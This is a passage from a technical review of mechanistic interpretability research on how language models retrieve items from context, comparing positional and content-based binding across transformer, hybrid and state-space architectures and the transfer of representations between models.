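Some doubt remains because the orders may not differ much in the positions that matter. The Valencia and Cusco stories both introduce the city first, then the job, then the name. If most of the sampled orders follow that pattern, a rough pointer such as "near the beginning" would succeed more often than estimated here.

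Induction is the clearest test, since a positional pointer would find the right pair only about one time in ten. It is also the task where request-patching fails in large models. Variengien and Winsor attribute this failure to several sets of heads that copy the request and search at overlapping layers. Alternatively, the large models may have converted the request into a pointer before the last token receives it. Such a pointer would fail when the order is random but work in tasks with a fixed order, which is roughly what they observed. The stories fit this explanation less well, since request-patching works there in large models too.

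One could test this without new prompts by checking whether the patched model outputs the item whose position in the target prompt matches the answer's position in the source prompt. For the other domains, shuffling the people in the article, the ingredients in the recipe and the variables in the code would be enough.

### Request, pointer and readout

These findings suggest dividing retrieval into three steps, in which the model represents the request, matches it against the context to obtain a pointer, and reads out the item. The two-step account combines the last two steps into "retrieve the answer". We can compare the possibilities using the version of the prompt pair in which Ann loves cod in the source. The question in the target is still what Tim loves, and patches in very early layers leave the answer as "tea" in every case.

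| What happens before the last token, and at it | Earlier middle layers | Later middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The last token carries the request until readout | ale | ale | cod |
| The last token receives the request and turns it into a pointer | ale | jam | cod |
| The question's key word finds the item, and the last token receives only a pointer | jam | jam | cod |
| The last token carries the request and a pointer together | a mixture of ale, jam and jam's neighbours | the same mixture | cod |
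| The model marks the matching item while reading, with the question first | tea | tea | cod |

"Jam" assumes a positional pointer. A reflexive pointer to "cod" would find nothing in the target.

ORION's stories fit the first row, as do Sen Sharma and colleagues' lists with the question last, though less cleanly. Qwen3-VL fits the third. Gur-Arieh and colleagues' long lists fit the fourth, and lists with the question first mostly fit the fifth. Prakash and colleagues' model performs both lookbacks at the last token, as in the second row, but it already represents the character in the question by an ordering code, so a patch would give the positional answer from the start. The clearest evidence for the second row would be a last token that carries a portable request in one range of layers and a positional pointer in a later one, but none of these studies reports this.

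Variengien and Winsor's results don't exclude it, though. In Pythia-2.8b, the source's answer takes over about ten layers after the layer where request-patching works best. They scored only three possible outputs in those layers, so they wouldn't have noticed if the model gave the item at the source's position for a few of them.

In every row, the last token holds information about which item to fetch before it holds the item itself, so that part of the two-step account is consistent with all these tests. The account also claims that this information is a request that works in any context, which is true for some tasks and false for others. This difference affects how the account can be used to control a model. Copying a trusted request into other prompts works if the vector means "the city". If it means "panel 4", the same patch would send the model to the wrong item whenever the layout changes,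 and the intervention would have to happen earlier, at the word in the question where the search takes place.

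## How retrieval differs between model architectures

A model can find "jam" by its position in a list only if it can represent positions. Attention alone provides very little positional information, because the score between a query and a key depends only on what the two vectors contain. Positional encoding adds this information. Many newer models weaken or remove the encoding in some layers, which affects whether they find an item by its position or by its content.

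### Rotary encoding, windows and hybrids

Most open models use rotary positional encoding (RoPE). Before a head compares a query with a key, it rotates each vector by an angle proportional to its position. If $R_p$ is the rotation for position $p$, the score becomes

$$(R_t\, q_t) \cdot (R_{t'}\, k_{t'}) = q_t \cdot R_{t'-t}\, k_{t'}$$

so it depends on the contents of the two vectors and on the distance between them. The speed of the rotation is a design choice. With slower rotation, a change in distance makes less difference to the score.

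Many models also save compute with sliding-window attention. In their local layers, a token can attend only to the most recent tokens, such as the last 1,024, while their global layers cover the whole prompt. Some of these models encode position differently in the two kinds of layer. Gemma-3 rotates query and key vectors much more slowly with position in its global layers, and Gemma-4 also leaves part of each vector unrotated there. Command R7B uses no positional encoding in its global layers. SmolLM3 has no sliding windows but drops positional encoding in every fourth layer. None of Variengien and Winsor's 18 models mixes layer types in this way.

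### Position and content in 22 models

Enouen and Galhotra ran the binding-matrix patches on 13 models that apply rotary encoding uniformly and nine hybrids, from eight families in all. Each model received 1,000 prompt pairs for each of the 29 datasets, with 20 groups of items per prompt. The patch replaced four positions near the end of the prompt, not only the last token, at the last layer before the retrieved answer appeared. They then counted positional (P), lexical (L) and reflexive (R) answers and calculated

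$$r_{\text{pos}} = \frac{P}{L + R}$$

The lexical and reflexive mechanisms are called "semantic" because both depend on the items themselves rather than their positions. The ratio was at least 0.59 in every rotary model and at most 0.53 in every hybrid.

| Model | Encoding in global layers | Positional | Lexical | Reflexive | Other or no effect | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | Rotary | 46% | 8% | 16% | 29% | 1.85 |
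| Gemma-2 27B | Rotary | 33% | 16% | 18% | 33% | 0.98 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | Rotary | 24% | 23% | 17% | 35% | 0.59 |
| Command R7B | None | 22% | 24% | 18% | 37% | 0.53 |
| SmolLM3 3B | None in every fourth layer | 19% | 16% | 22% | 43% | 0.49 |
| Gemma-3 27B | Slower rotation | 21% | 20% | 43% | 17% | 0.34 |
| Gemma-4 2B | Slower, partial rotation | 17% | 33% | 28% | 22% | 0.28 |

The rate of positional answers only narrowly separates the rotary models from the hybrids. Llama-3.1 8B and Command R7B differ by about two points, and the groups overlap on some tasks. Stronger evidence of a difference is that the positional answer is the most common of the three in all 13 rotary models and in none of the hybrids. Even so, lexical and reflexive answers together outnumber positional ones in nine of the rotary models, so saying that these models rely primarily on position slightly overstates the result.

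The real gap between rotary and hybrid models may be wider than the ratios show. A positional pointer that lands one row off counts as "other", and Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that such pointers are imprecise in the middle of a long list. These "other" answers, which fit none of the mechanisms, make up 31% of the total in the average rotary model and 21% in the average hybrid. If many of them are near misses, the ratio underestimates positional retrieval, mostly in the rotary models.

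The ranking within the hybrids is harder to explain. Command R7B and SmolLM3, which remove positional encoding completely from some layers, have the highest ratios of the nine. The Gemma models, which only weaken the encoding, have lower ratios. Gemma's short local windows (512 or 1,024 tokens) might contribute, but so could its training data.

These results are evidence against the claim that the same information passes between the steps in every model, because the lexical answer that request-patching predicts made up only 8% to 33% of outcomes. A patch at an earlier layer might have transferred more requests. The steps still occurred in the same order, since in each model the patch carried information about which item to fetch before it carried the item. In Gemma-4 2B, patching first had an effect at layer 19, lexical answers rose sharply at layer 24, and the source's own answer transferred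 fully from layer 30. Layers 19, 24 and 29 all use global attention, so the architecture seems to restrict where the steps can happen without changing their order.

### Removing positional encoding in a controlled comparison

The 22 models differ in much more than positional encoding. To isolate its effect, Enouen and Galhotra used three versions of a 665-million-parameter model that Qiao and colleagues had trained in the same way on 100 billion tokens, with prompts of up to 16,000 tokens. A short additional training stage extended each version to 32,000 tokens.

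| Version | Positional | Lexical | Ratio (16K) | Ratio (32K) | Place in list decodable (16K) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotary in every layer | 17.6% | 56.6% | 0.30 | 0.26 | 94.8% |
| Half the layers local, rotary everywhere | 19.4% | 46.6% | 0.40 | 0.27 | 91.6% |
| Half the layers local, no encoding in global layers | 10.0% | 68.6% | 0.14 | 0.13 | 82.7% |

Adding windows alone did not make retrieval more semantic, but also removing rotary encoding from the global layers halved the ratio relative to the plain rotary model. Each version was trained only once, so chance variation between runs could explain the differences. The 32K models are continuations of the 16K ones, so they are not independent repetitions.

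At 0.30, even the fully rotary version would count as strongly semantic among the 22 larger models. Enouen and Galhotra attribute this to the task. They used only the dataset about objects in boxes, which has a strong lexical bias, because base models this small fail most of the 29 datasets. Each sentence names an object and then its box, and the question asks for the box. Because the answer comes second, the lexical mechanism works and the reflexive one is unnecessary. Reflexive answers made up only 1% to 2% of the total. The absolute ratios therefore can't be compared with those of the larger models, but the differences between the three versions are still informative.

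The last column of the table suggests why the shift occurs. A linear probe at each box's letter decoded the box's place in the list less accurately in the hybrid, but decoded the paired object with about 99% accuracy in all versions. The hypothesis is that local layers have position information but attend to only 128 tokens, while global layers attend to the whole list but have to infer its order. The model would then learn weaker ordering codes and rely on content instead. The probe shows only that the ordering codes are harder to decode. Training models with different window sizes would test the hypothesis directly, since a shorter window should strengthen the shift, but nobody has done this.

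### Effects on long prompts

On RULER, a set of 13 long-prompt tasks, the hybrid scored 58.3 overall at 16,000 tokens, and the rotary version scored 47.1. The gains came mostly from the tasks of collecting several values and answering questions about documents (43.4 against 38.7). The two versions scored about the same on tracking variables and counting words. When the prompt contained several keys and the model had to return the value of one, the hybrid's score fell from 91.2 to 78.0.

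Enouen and Galhotra interpret this as a trade-off in which searching by content helps a model find everything relevant but makes similar keys easier to confuse. On their test with four competing keys, each made of four words, the rotary version's lead roughly tripled to 27.2 points when the keys shared two words instead of none. With three shared words, every version did worse and the lead narrowed to 18.2 points.

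Two results don't fit this explanation well. First, the windowed rotary version also did worse than the plain one at every level of similarity, although its ratio was no lower. At 32,000 tokens about half of its errors contained none of the four values, whereas at least 82% of the hybrid's errors were a competing key's value, so the windowed version and the hybrid may fail for different reasons. Second, the hybrid made some of its largest gains on another RULER task with several competing keys. Whatever the explanation, the scores show that models trained on the same data can differ in behaviour as well as mechanism once prompts are long, which limits even the weakest claim of universality.

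### Attention heads in three one-billion-parameter models

Models that use the same kind of information might still depend on different kinds of heads. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026) compared Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B on four tasks. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which activates only some of its MLPs for each token, so it uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters at a time. Pythia was trained on different data from the other two.

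Xu grouped heads by where they attend, for example to the preceding token or from the end of the prompt to the correct name. Xu then replaced each group's output with its average over many prompts and measured the change in accuracy. As a control, Xu did the same with random heads from the same layers, drawn ten times. This table gives the groups with the most important effects and the change in percentage points.

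| Task | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete a sentence with the name that isn't repeated | Previous-token heads, −82 | Heads that attend to the repeated name, −32 | Heads that attend to the right name, −18 |
| Give a year later than the start year | Heads that attend to the start year, −69 | Heads that attend to the start year, −0.6 | Previous-token heads, −6 |
| Continue a sequence such as the days of the week | Sequence heads, −38; previous-token heads, −28 | Sequence heads, −81 | Previous-token heads, −58 |
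| Say which of two cities a person lives in | Induction heads, −14 | Previous-token heads, −32 | Previous-token heads, −38 |

The models differ most clearly on the name task, where removing the previous-token heads nearly eliminated Pythia's performance but raised accuracy by 6 points in OLMo and 26 in OLMoE. On the year task, removing OLMo's start-year heads barely changed its accuracy but greatly reduced its confidence, so measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed their contribution. OLMo's 81-point drop on the sequence task is only partly specific to the removed heads, since removing random heads from the same layer lowered accuracy by 58 points on average.

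Xu concludes that no two of the 12 combinations share the same main group of heads at a comparable effect size. The last row, the task most like retrieval from a context, is an exception. OLMo and OLMoE answered 79% and 91% of these prompts correctly, and both depended most on previous-token heads, with similar losses. Pythia answered only 49% correctly, so it would have failed Variengien and Winsor's accuracy filter. Disabling the five heads selected using the city task's attention pattern raised Pythia's accuracy to 86%. Most of these heads attend mainly to the first token of the prompt, and they seem to have been interfering with the answer.

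The study is good evidence against the claim that the same kinds of components carry out retrieval, at least for the name task. It doesn't test the two-step account, because removing heads can't show whether a request reaches the last token before the answer. It also can't separate the effects of architecture from chance differences between training runs, because it used only one trained copy of each model. The setup may also be unusual, since GPT-2 small preferred the right name on only 57% of Xu's prompts but got 92% of a similar set right in the MIB benchmark.

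Xu predicts that if the differences persist at 70 billion parameters and above, a circuit found in Llama 3 70B wouldn't transfer to Claude or GPT-4. The study includes no models of that size, so this prediction is untested. Xu also hypothesizes that mixture-of-experts models build many tasks on previous-token heads, based on three tasks in OLMoE.

### Retrieval without attention

Recurrent language models can't look back at earlier tokens. Mamba, the best-known recent design, belongs to the family of state-space models, which compress everything read so far into a state of fixed size in each layer:

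$$h_t = \bar{A}_t\, h_{t-1} + \bar{B}_t\, x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t^\top h_t$$

Here $x_t$ is the vector at position $t$ and $h_t$ is the state. $\bar{A}_t$ determines how much of the old state is kept, $\bar{B}_t$ determines what the layer writes, and $C_t$ determines what it reads out. All three depend on the current token. This makes a form of the two-step account possible, in which a request at the last token sets $C_t$ and so selects what to read, provided the answer is already in the state.

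In *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models* (2025), Arora, Rathi and colleagues trained small models to continue lists such as "A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C" with "3". They corrupted the first "C", then restored the normal vector at one position between the first and second layers. In the transformer, restoring the vector at "3" fully recovered the answer, so the first layer had stored the key at its value's position, as in induction. In Mamba, restoring that vector had no effect, and only restoring the one at the final token helped. A single layer had both matched the key and delivered the answer, so patching between layers could not separate the two steps. The models behaved fairly similarly, with the best Mamba model giving the right answer a probability of 90% and the transformer 100%, but they did not share the same sequence of steps across layers.

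Larger pretrained models seem to be more alike in how they retrieve information. *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models* (Bick, Xing and Gu, 2025) studies multiple-choice questions that the model answers by letter. In Llama-3.1-8B, a "gather" head collects each option's content at the option's last token, and one layer later, at the end of the prompt, an "aggregate" head reads the right one. With the later layers and the other heads in these two layers removed, disabling either head reduced accuracy from 66% to about 25%, which is chance. Two Mamba-type models had the same two stages, though less sharply focused and spread over more heads.

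Of those two models, only Falcon-Mamba-7B is independent evidence, because Llamba-8B learned by imitating Llama-3.1-8B and has its heads in the same layers. Bick and colleagues attribute their disagreement with Arora and colleagues to the latter's use of very shallow models and synthetic tasks. This is plausible, since a model with two or three layers has little room to separate the steps, but nobody has run both experiments on the same models.

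Mamba, a recurrent model, does badly at retrieval even when the question comes first, although it could then in principle store only the item it needs. Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026), in *Beyond State Capacity*, gave two Mamba-2 models of 7 to 8 billion parameters a name to look for, followed by a phone book of up to several hundred entries. Putting the word "target" before the right entry more than doubled one model's accuracy on long phone books. They then patched the model's gates, which control how strongly each layer writes a token to its state. Copying the gate values from the run with "target" into the run without it, at just the ten digits of the phone number, recovered nearly all of the improvement. Copying them in the other direction removed it.

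The gates can therefore select the right entry, but without the extra word the signal arrives too late for some of the layers that matter most for storing the number. A probe needed nearly ten layers before it could fully tell the right entry from the others, and the gates took several more to reflect the difference. Transformers also mark matching items when the question comes first, as Sen Sharma and colleagues found with lists, but their later layers can still attend to an item that an earlier layer failed to mark.

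### Hybrids of attention and recurrence

Many recent open models combine recurrent layers with a few attention layers. In *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, Michalak and Abreu (2025) switched off all attention in three such models, and the models' accuracy at finding one fact in a long text fell to zero. Repeating the text and the question didn't help. In Jamba, a 51-billion-parameter hybrid, keeping about 15% of the attention heads was enough for near-perfect retrieval. Bick and colleagues found a similar dependence on attention in Zamba2-7B. Disabling nine attention heads at the last token cut multiple-choice accuracy from 64% to 35% but left performance on knowledge tasks unchanged.

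Michalak and Abreu conclude that retrieval depends exclusively on attention and that the recurrent layers contribute nothing. Retrieval in their models does fail without attention, but this doesn't show that the recurrent layers contribute nothing, because they could still prepare the query. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) found that recurrent layers of the linear-attention type construct the query, and ordinary attention uses it to look up the item. The result held for two recurrent designs, Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2, though larger models spread the construction over several blocks. This fits the two-step account, with different components responsible for each step.

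In hybrid models with recurrent layers, the query may contain different information from that used by the mechanisms known in transformers. When Enouen and Galhotra ran their patches on three such hybrids, the positional ratios were 0.72 for Qwen3.5 4B, 0.60 for Granite-4.0-H 1B and 0.59 for RecurrentGemma 2B. Granite's attention layers have no positional encoding, yet its ratio is above those of all nine attention-only hybrids, perhaps because recurrent layers process tokens in order and so represent position. In Granite and RecurrentGemma, nearly half the answers fitted none of the three mechanisms. Such models may also have difficulty using position precisely. In *Retrievit* (2026), hybrids were better than transformers at finding a matching sequence of tokens but worse at retrieving by position.

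### Planning a rhyme

Rhyming verse offers a comparison outside retrieval. To rhyme with "She felt a sudden sense of fright", a model has to end the next line with a word like "night". *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) tested 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. In the largest model of each family, a probe at the line break between the two lines could predict the coming rhyme well, which might suggest that all three models plan the rhyme there.

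Patching gave a different result. When Ma and Rui replaced the vectors at the line break with those from a poem with another rhyme, Gemma-3-27B switched to the new rhyme in 67% of cases, and no other model did so in more than 7%. Patching the last word of the line instead changed the rhyme in 75% to 85% of cases in each of the three largest models. In Gemma-3-27B, the rhyme information moves from that word to the line break around layer 30, and five attention heads carry most of it. The experiment used only five pairs of poems, but the gap between 67% and 7% is too large for the small sample to matter much.

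*What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) calls implicit planning universal after studying 23 models. Adding a vector for a new rhyme at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in every model, and also the words leading up to it. Adding it at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma-2 9B and Gemma-3 27B. The two studies therefore largely agree on the facts, although Gemma-3 27B is not unique once older models are included. The models share the behaviour and perhaps a general strategy, but they differ in the position from which later computation reads the rhyme.

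Positional encoding alone can't explain this difference. The 4- and 12-billion-parameter Gemma-3 models use the same kind of hybrid encoding as the 27-billion-parameter model and split the line ending into the same tokens, yet patching their line breaks never changed the rhyme.

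## What is shared across tasks, sizes and separately trained models

Models that hold an intermediate result at different positions or in different layers may still have much in common. Researchers look for three kinds of sharing, each with its own test:

- One model may use the same heads for several tasks. To test this, researchers find the heads on one task and then disable or patch them on another.
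- Models of different sizes, or one model at different points in training, may contain heads with the same role. Here the researcher defines the role by what a head does and looks for it in each model.
- One model may be able to use another's activations. The test is to translate a vector from the first model into the second model's space, insert it and check the output.

Evidence for one kind of sharing doesn't establish another. A model could reuse the same heads for every task and still be unable to use any vector from another model.

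### Heads that work for many relations

In 2024, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick reported an early case of attention heads being reused across tasks. In GPT-2 medium, the circuit for completing a sentence with the name that isn't repeated shared about 78% of its attention heads with the circuit for stating the colour of an object in a list.

Zheng and Shi (2026), in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, looked for attention heads that contribute to the same retrieval error across different relations. After "The capital of Japan is Tokyo. The capital of China is", a model gives "Tokyo" a higher probability than it would without the first sentence. This tendency to repeat an earlier word that doesn't answer the question is called contextual entrainment. They tested 19 relations, such as capitals, colours and materials, grouped into four families. For each relation, they used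 an automated search to choose 80 of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B to disable so that the model would favour the right answer. They repeated the search for each family and for all 19 relations together.

Let $M$ be the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the distractor ("Tokyo"). Zheng and Shi measured

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{M_{\text{off}}(x_{\text{attack}}) - M(x_{\text{attack}})}{M(x_{\text{clean}}) - M(x_{\text{attack}})}$$

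where $x_{\text{attack}}$ includes the distracting sentence, $x_{\text{clean}}$ leaves it out, and "off" means that the heads are disabled. If the distractor lowers the gap from 5 to 1 and disabling the heads raises it to 4, recovery is 0.75. If disabling them raises it to 7, recovery is 1.5.

| 80 disabled heads | Average recovery |
|---|---|
| Found on all relations together | 1.464 |
| Found on the tested relation | 1.404 |
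| Found on the relation's family | 1.306 |
| Found on the family, excluding the globally shared heads | 0.959 |
| Rarely chosen by the single-relation searches | 0.082 |
| Random | −0.091 |

The fall from 1.306 to 0.959 understates what the shared heads contribute to the family sets, because Zheng and Shi replaced the excluded heads with the next ones in the ranking to keep each set at 80. About half the heads in each set were new, so the fall reflects only the difference between the shared heads and their replacements. In one family, taxonomy, the replacements did slightly better (0.997 against 0.943).

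The single-relation searches are clearer evidence of a common core. Together they found 75 of the 80 globally shared heads, and a typical search found 33, when chance would give about 6. Two sets of 80 heads with 33 in common overlap by about 26% on the measure that gave 18% for Pythia-2.8b's prompts, so overlap can be low even when many tasks use some of the same heads. Heads found on one relation still worked best on that relation, and they worked slightly better on other relations in its family than on unrelated ones.

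A recovery above 1 means that disabling the heads does more than undo the distraction. In a gentler test, Zheng and Shi left the heads on but replaced their outputs at the last token with those from the clean prompt. This restored 60% of the lost gap for the globally shared heads and 6.5% for the rarely chosen ones. The main pattern also held in Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. But these heads copy a distractor, and the study doesn't show that they also retrieve correct answers. Disabling them barely affected the model's recall of facts from training. On tests that depended on the prompt, the correct answer was among the model's top ten 67% of the time with the heads on and 61% with them disabled.

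### Shared heads for grammar

Grammar also requires a model to carry information from an earlier word to the last token. In "The man knows who the teacher liked", "who" fills the place of the missing object, so the sentence can end after "liked". With "that" instead, an object has to follow. In *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, Kumon and Yanaka (2026) patched activations between such pairs in seven constructions. In Pythia 1B, the same few heads, and three in particular, carried the information in all seven. Amplifying those three heads improved or maintained the model's accuracy on other sentences with a missing phrase, including kinds they hadn't used to find the heads.

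They found no such common set for "any" and "ever", which need a word like "no" or "if" earlier in the sentence. Linguists also group these eight constructions together, but the most important components differed from one construction to another. In grammar, as in retrieval, a shared description therefore does not guarantee a shared mechanism.

The same model may also reuse heads across languages. In *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026) studied verb agreement in 29 languages and six models. They patched each head between prompts with different subjects, such as "I" and "she", and recorded how much each head mattered. The models used more similar sets of heads for two languages that conjugate their verbs than for one that does and one that doesn't. The heads used for English were closer to those used for the conjugating languages when the verb needed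 its third-person "-s" than when it didn't, which suggests that the heads a model uses depend on the grammatical operation rather than the language.

Gidi and colleagues also found that heads important in two languages attend to similar things in both, with a similarity of about 0.93. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because they sorted attention into only three categories (the pronoun, the infinitive and everything else), and about 70% of it went to "everything else". *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about reuse from tests of three grammatical phenomena in 15 languages and four models. Both studies compare languages within one model at a time, so neither shows that different models use equivalent heads.

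### Tasks that combine two operations

Some tasks need two operations in a row, such as finding a country's capital and then writing it in upper case. Yang, Li and colleagues (EMNLP 2025) tested 15 such tasks, which models had to infer from examples. They hid the examples from a chosen layer and all later ones, and patched activations between tasks. They found that models learn the two operations from the examples at different depths. They then used the logit lens, which decodes a middle layer's vector as if it were the final one, and saw the operations take place in order across the layers.

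This extends the idea of stages beyond a single lookup. However, the logit lens shows only what researchers can decode, and some order is inevitable when the second operation needs the first one's result. The consistency of the depths is more informative than the order, but it doesn't imply that two tasks with the same second operation use the same heads for it.

### Circuits across sizes and during training

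In 2024 Tigges, Hanna and colleagues followed the circuits for several simple tasks through the training of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The abilities and the types of heads responsible for them appeared after similar amounts of training text in models of different sizes. Individual heads sometimes lost a role and others took it over, but the overall algorithm stayed the same. Trott's previous-token heads also appeared at nearly the same point in training in four sizes of Pythia, and binding heads similarly recur in Qwen3-VL models from 2 to 32 billion parameters. Each of these comparisons, however, covers only one model family.

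Kumon and Yanaka found evidence that models develop the mechanism for a common construction sooner than for a rare one. Embedded questions ("The man knows who the teacher liked") are about 15 times as common in English text as sentences like "Who the dancer is listening to is you". In Pythia 1B, the effect of patching was close to its final level by training step 4,000 for the common construction, but still below its final level at step 10,000 for the rare one. The model ended up using the same mechanism for both. Two models that seem to differ, especially on rare kinds of prompt, might therefore be at different stages of the same development.

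The shared mechanism appeared in Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and in two sizes of Gemma 3. Its location depended on the number of layers, which is a problem for comparing models by relative depth. Pythia 2.8B and 6.9B, which have the same number of layers and differ only in width, had similar profiles, while the mechanism appeared earlier in models with more layers than Pythia 1B.

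### Retrieval heads across models and languages

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, looked for attention heads that copy tokens from the context in four model families. They hid a sentence (the "needle") in up to 50,000 tokens of unrelated text, asked about it, and recorded where each head attended while the model wrote its answer. They counted a head as copying a needle token if it attended most strongly to that token when the model wrote the same token. A head's retrieval score is the number of needle tokens it copies, divided by the length of the needle.

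Every model had retrieval heads, but only 3% to 6% of heads scored above 0.1, Wu and colleagues' cut-off for a retrieval head. Disabling the top 50 brought every model's score on the needle test below 50, while disabling random heads had a much smaller effect. In one example, a model with some of its retrieval heads disabled still mentioned the sandwich in the needle but left out the park where one should eat it. In a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters, twelve heads were active on every needle, and weaker ones responded only to particular words or contexts. Pythia-2.8b had a similar mixture, with some heads contributing only when the answer was a certain city.

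Scores over all heads correlated above 0.8 between a base model and the models developed from it, but below 0.1 between families. Wu and colleagues attribute the low correlation to different training recipes. But the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so even two runs of one recipe could correlate weakly. The high correlation shows that further training preserves the heads a model already has, but it doesn't show that independent training leads to the same ones. The families share the role and the rough proportion of heads that fill it.

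In *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models*, Patel, Trivedi and colleagues (2026) repeated the search in English, German, Chinese, Swahili and Afrikaans.

| Model | Retrieval heads in at least one language | In all five | Share of all retrieval heads | Share of an average language's heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 203 | 117 | 57.6% | 73% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 183 | 84 | 45.9% | 63% |
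| Phi-3.5 | 212 | 88 | 41.5% | 63% |

The last column, calculated from Patel and colleagues' counts, is higher because a head that serves only Swahili adds to the total for all five languages but not to the total for German. If each language's heads in Qwen were selected at random, we'd expect fewer than one head to serve all five. The totals can't be compared with those of Wu and colleagues, because Patel and colleagues counted every head that scored at least 0.01, while the earlier cut-off was 0.1.

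They then wrote the needle in one language and asked for the answer in another, to find heads that attend to a word while the model writes its translation. In Qwen2.5-7B, only 2 of the top 15 of these "retrieval-transition heads" for German were among its top 15 retrieval heads. The transition heads were mostly in the middle layers, whereas many of the strongest retrieval heads were in the last three. The retrieval score favours late heads because it counts only attention to the exact word the model is about to write. It would miss a head that matches the request to the context or passes on a pointer.

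Disabling 25 transition heads lowered Qwen's accuracy on a German reasoning benchmark from 41% to 7%, while disabling 25 retrieval heads lowered it to 35%. In Chinese, the two interventions had almost the same effect. Patel and colleagues noticed that models without their transition heads were less consistent in sticking to one language, so some of the drop in accuracy may come from trouble with the output language rather than failed retrieval.

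### Agreement between separately trained models

Retrieval heads show that a role can recur in separately trained models, but not that the models represent the same things. *What, Where, and How* examined this in two code models, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B. For 58 Python concepts and 57 Rust concepts, such as `import` and `while`, it measured how much of each concept's circuit responds to the concept itself and not just to the keyword.

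- **What:** the two models' rankings of the concepts correlated at 0.64 for Python and 0.67 for Rust.
- **Where:** the concept-specific share peaked around layers 17 to 19 in Qwen and layers 6 to 7 in DeepSeek, in both programming languages.
- **How:** for six Python keywords, Qwen's circuits grew sharply at layers 2 and 3, while DeepSeek's stayed nearly empty until layers 10 to 12.

The study concludes that universality holds for content but not for organisation. It uses the same fixed threshold in both models to decide whether a neuron is active, so a difference in typical activation size could account for part of the second and third results. The causal check covered only Qwen on Python, where disabling the concept-specific neurons clearly had the expected effect for four of the seven concepts reported. The practical lesson for retrieval is to locate the request separately in each model,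 as Variengien and Winsor did, rather than reuse a layer number from another model.

There is also geometric evidence for shared content. In 2025 Cheng, Doimo and colleagues examined five language models and found a phase in which the representations vary along an unusually large number of dimensions. In this phase, one model's representations predict another's. But this is a correlation, and doesn't show that the second model could use the first one's vectors.

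### Carrying an activation into another model

To test that, researchers run both models on the same texts and fit a map from the vectors of model A to those of model B. The simplest version is

$$\hat{z}_B = W z_A + b$$

with the matrix $W$ and the vector $b$ chosen to minimise the squared error. They then map a vector from a new prompt, insert it into model B and see whether B responds as it would to its own vector.

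Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, transferred vectors between small models that had each been trained on a single language. They used translated sentences to fit a rotation between an English and a German model. They then rotated the English model's vectors for the country in a prompt like "The capital of France is" and inserted them into the German model at the name of a different country in the German version of the prompt. The German model's probability for the capital of the inserted country rose in 85% of cases, compared with 98% when they used the German model's own vectors and about 50% when they used random ones. The rate was lower for French, Spanish, Japanese and Chinese models, with a minimum of 66%.

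This is good evidence of compatible content, because the rotation was fitted to ordinary sentences and never to questions about capitals. But the measure counts any rise in probability, even one too small to change the model's answer.

More studies have moved directions between models than whole vectors. A direction might separate positive from negative reviews, or push a model towards some behaviour when added to its residual stream. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) moved such steering vectors between models within the Llama 3 and GPT-2 families, and in most cases they had similar effects in the new model. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) used an affine map to move steering vectors from a small model to a larger one.

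The largest comparison, *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* by Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), covers 110 ordered pairs of models from five families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. One direction it tests scores candidate answers by how likely they are to be correct. When this direction was transferred from another model using a map fitted on ordinary questions, it achieved only 16% of the accuracy gain of the target model's own direction on ARC, a science exam. Adding unlabelled examples of questions with candidate answers to the map's data raised this to 88%. For a direction that detects positive reviews, adding reviews to the map's data raised accuracy from 81.7% to 89.6%, about the same as the target model's own direction (89.5%).

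The ordinary questions already included 600 from ARC, but without candidate answers, and the direction applies to a question followed by an answer. Armstrong and colleagues describe this problem with a coverage score $c$, which is close to 1 when the map's data vary strongly along the direction and 0 when they don't vary along it at all. If the two models correspond linearly, the angle $\theta$ between the carried direction and the target's own satisfies

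$$\sin\theta \le \kappa\sqrt{1-c^2}$$

where $\kappa$ is at least 1 and depends on the pair of models and the direction. Adding the ARC examples raised $c$ from 0.58 to 0.83. Poor coverage may also explain a result in *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025). A vector for steering Gemma-2 2B's output language worked in 42% of cases for Czech when it came from the model itself, but in only 2% when it came from Gemma-2 9B. Languages that are more common in web text transferred better.

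Directions also seem to transfer between models better than full vectors do. *VERS* (2026) transferred a steering direction from a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to a 235-billion-parameter one, where it still worked. The study also includes a tool that describes an activation in words and rebuilds it from the description. The rebuilt vector kept 63% of the original's variance on the small model, but only 33% to 39% when the tool was applied to larger models through linear maps.

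*SharedSAE* (2026) replaces the separate maps with one dictionary of features for four models. It adds a feature to each model and compares the 30 tokens the feature promotes most. When it steered with 12 of these features, the three models whose vectors have the same length responded almost identically to interventions of the same strength.

### How a map can succeed without a shared mechanism

A flexible enough map from model A's vectors to model B's can perform the computation itself, as the map did when Sutter and colleagues matched an algorithm to untrained Pythia models. As long as A's vector identifies the question in some way, the map can output the vector that B would have produced. B then answers correctly, even if A has no representation of the request that its own later layers could use.

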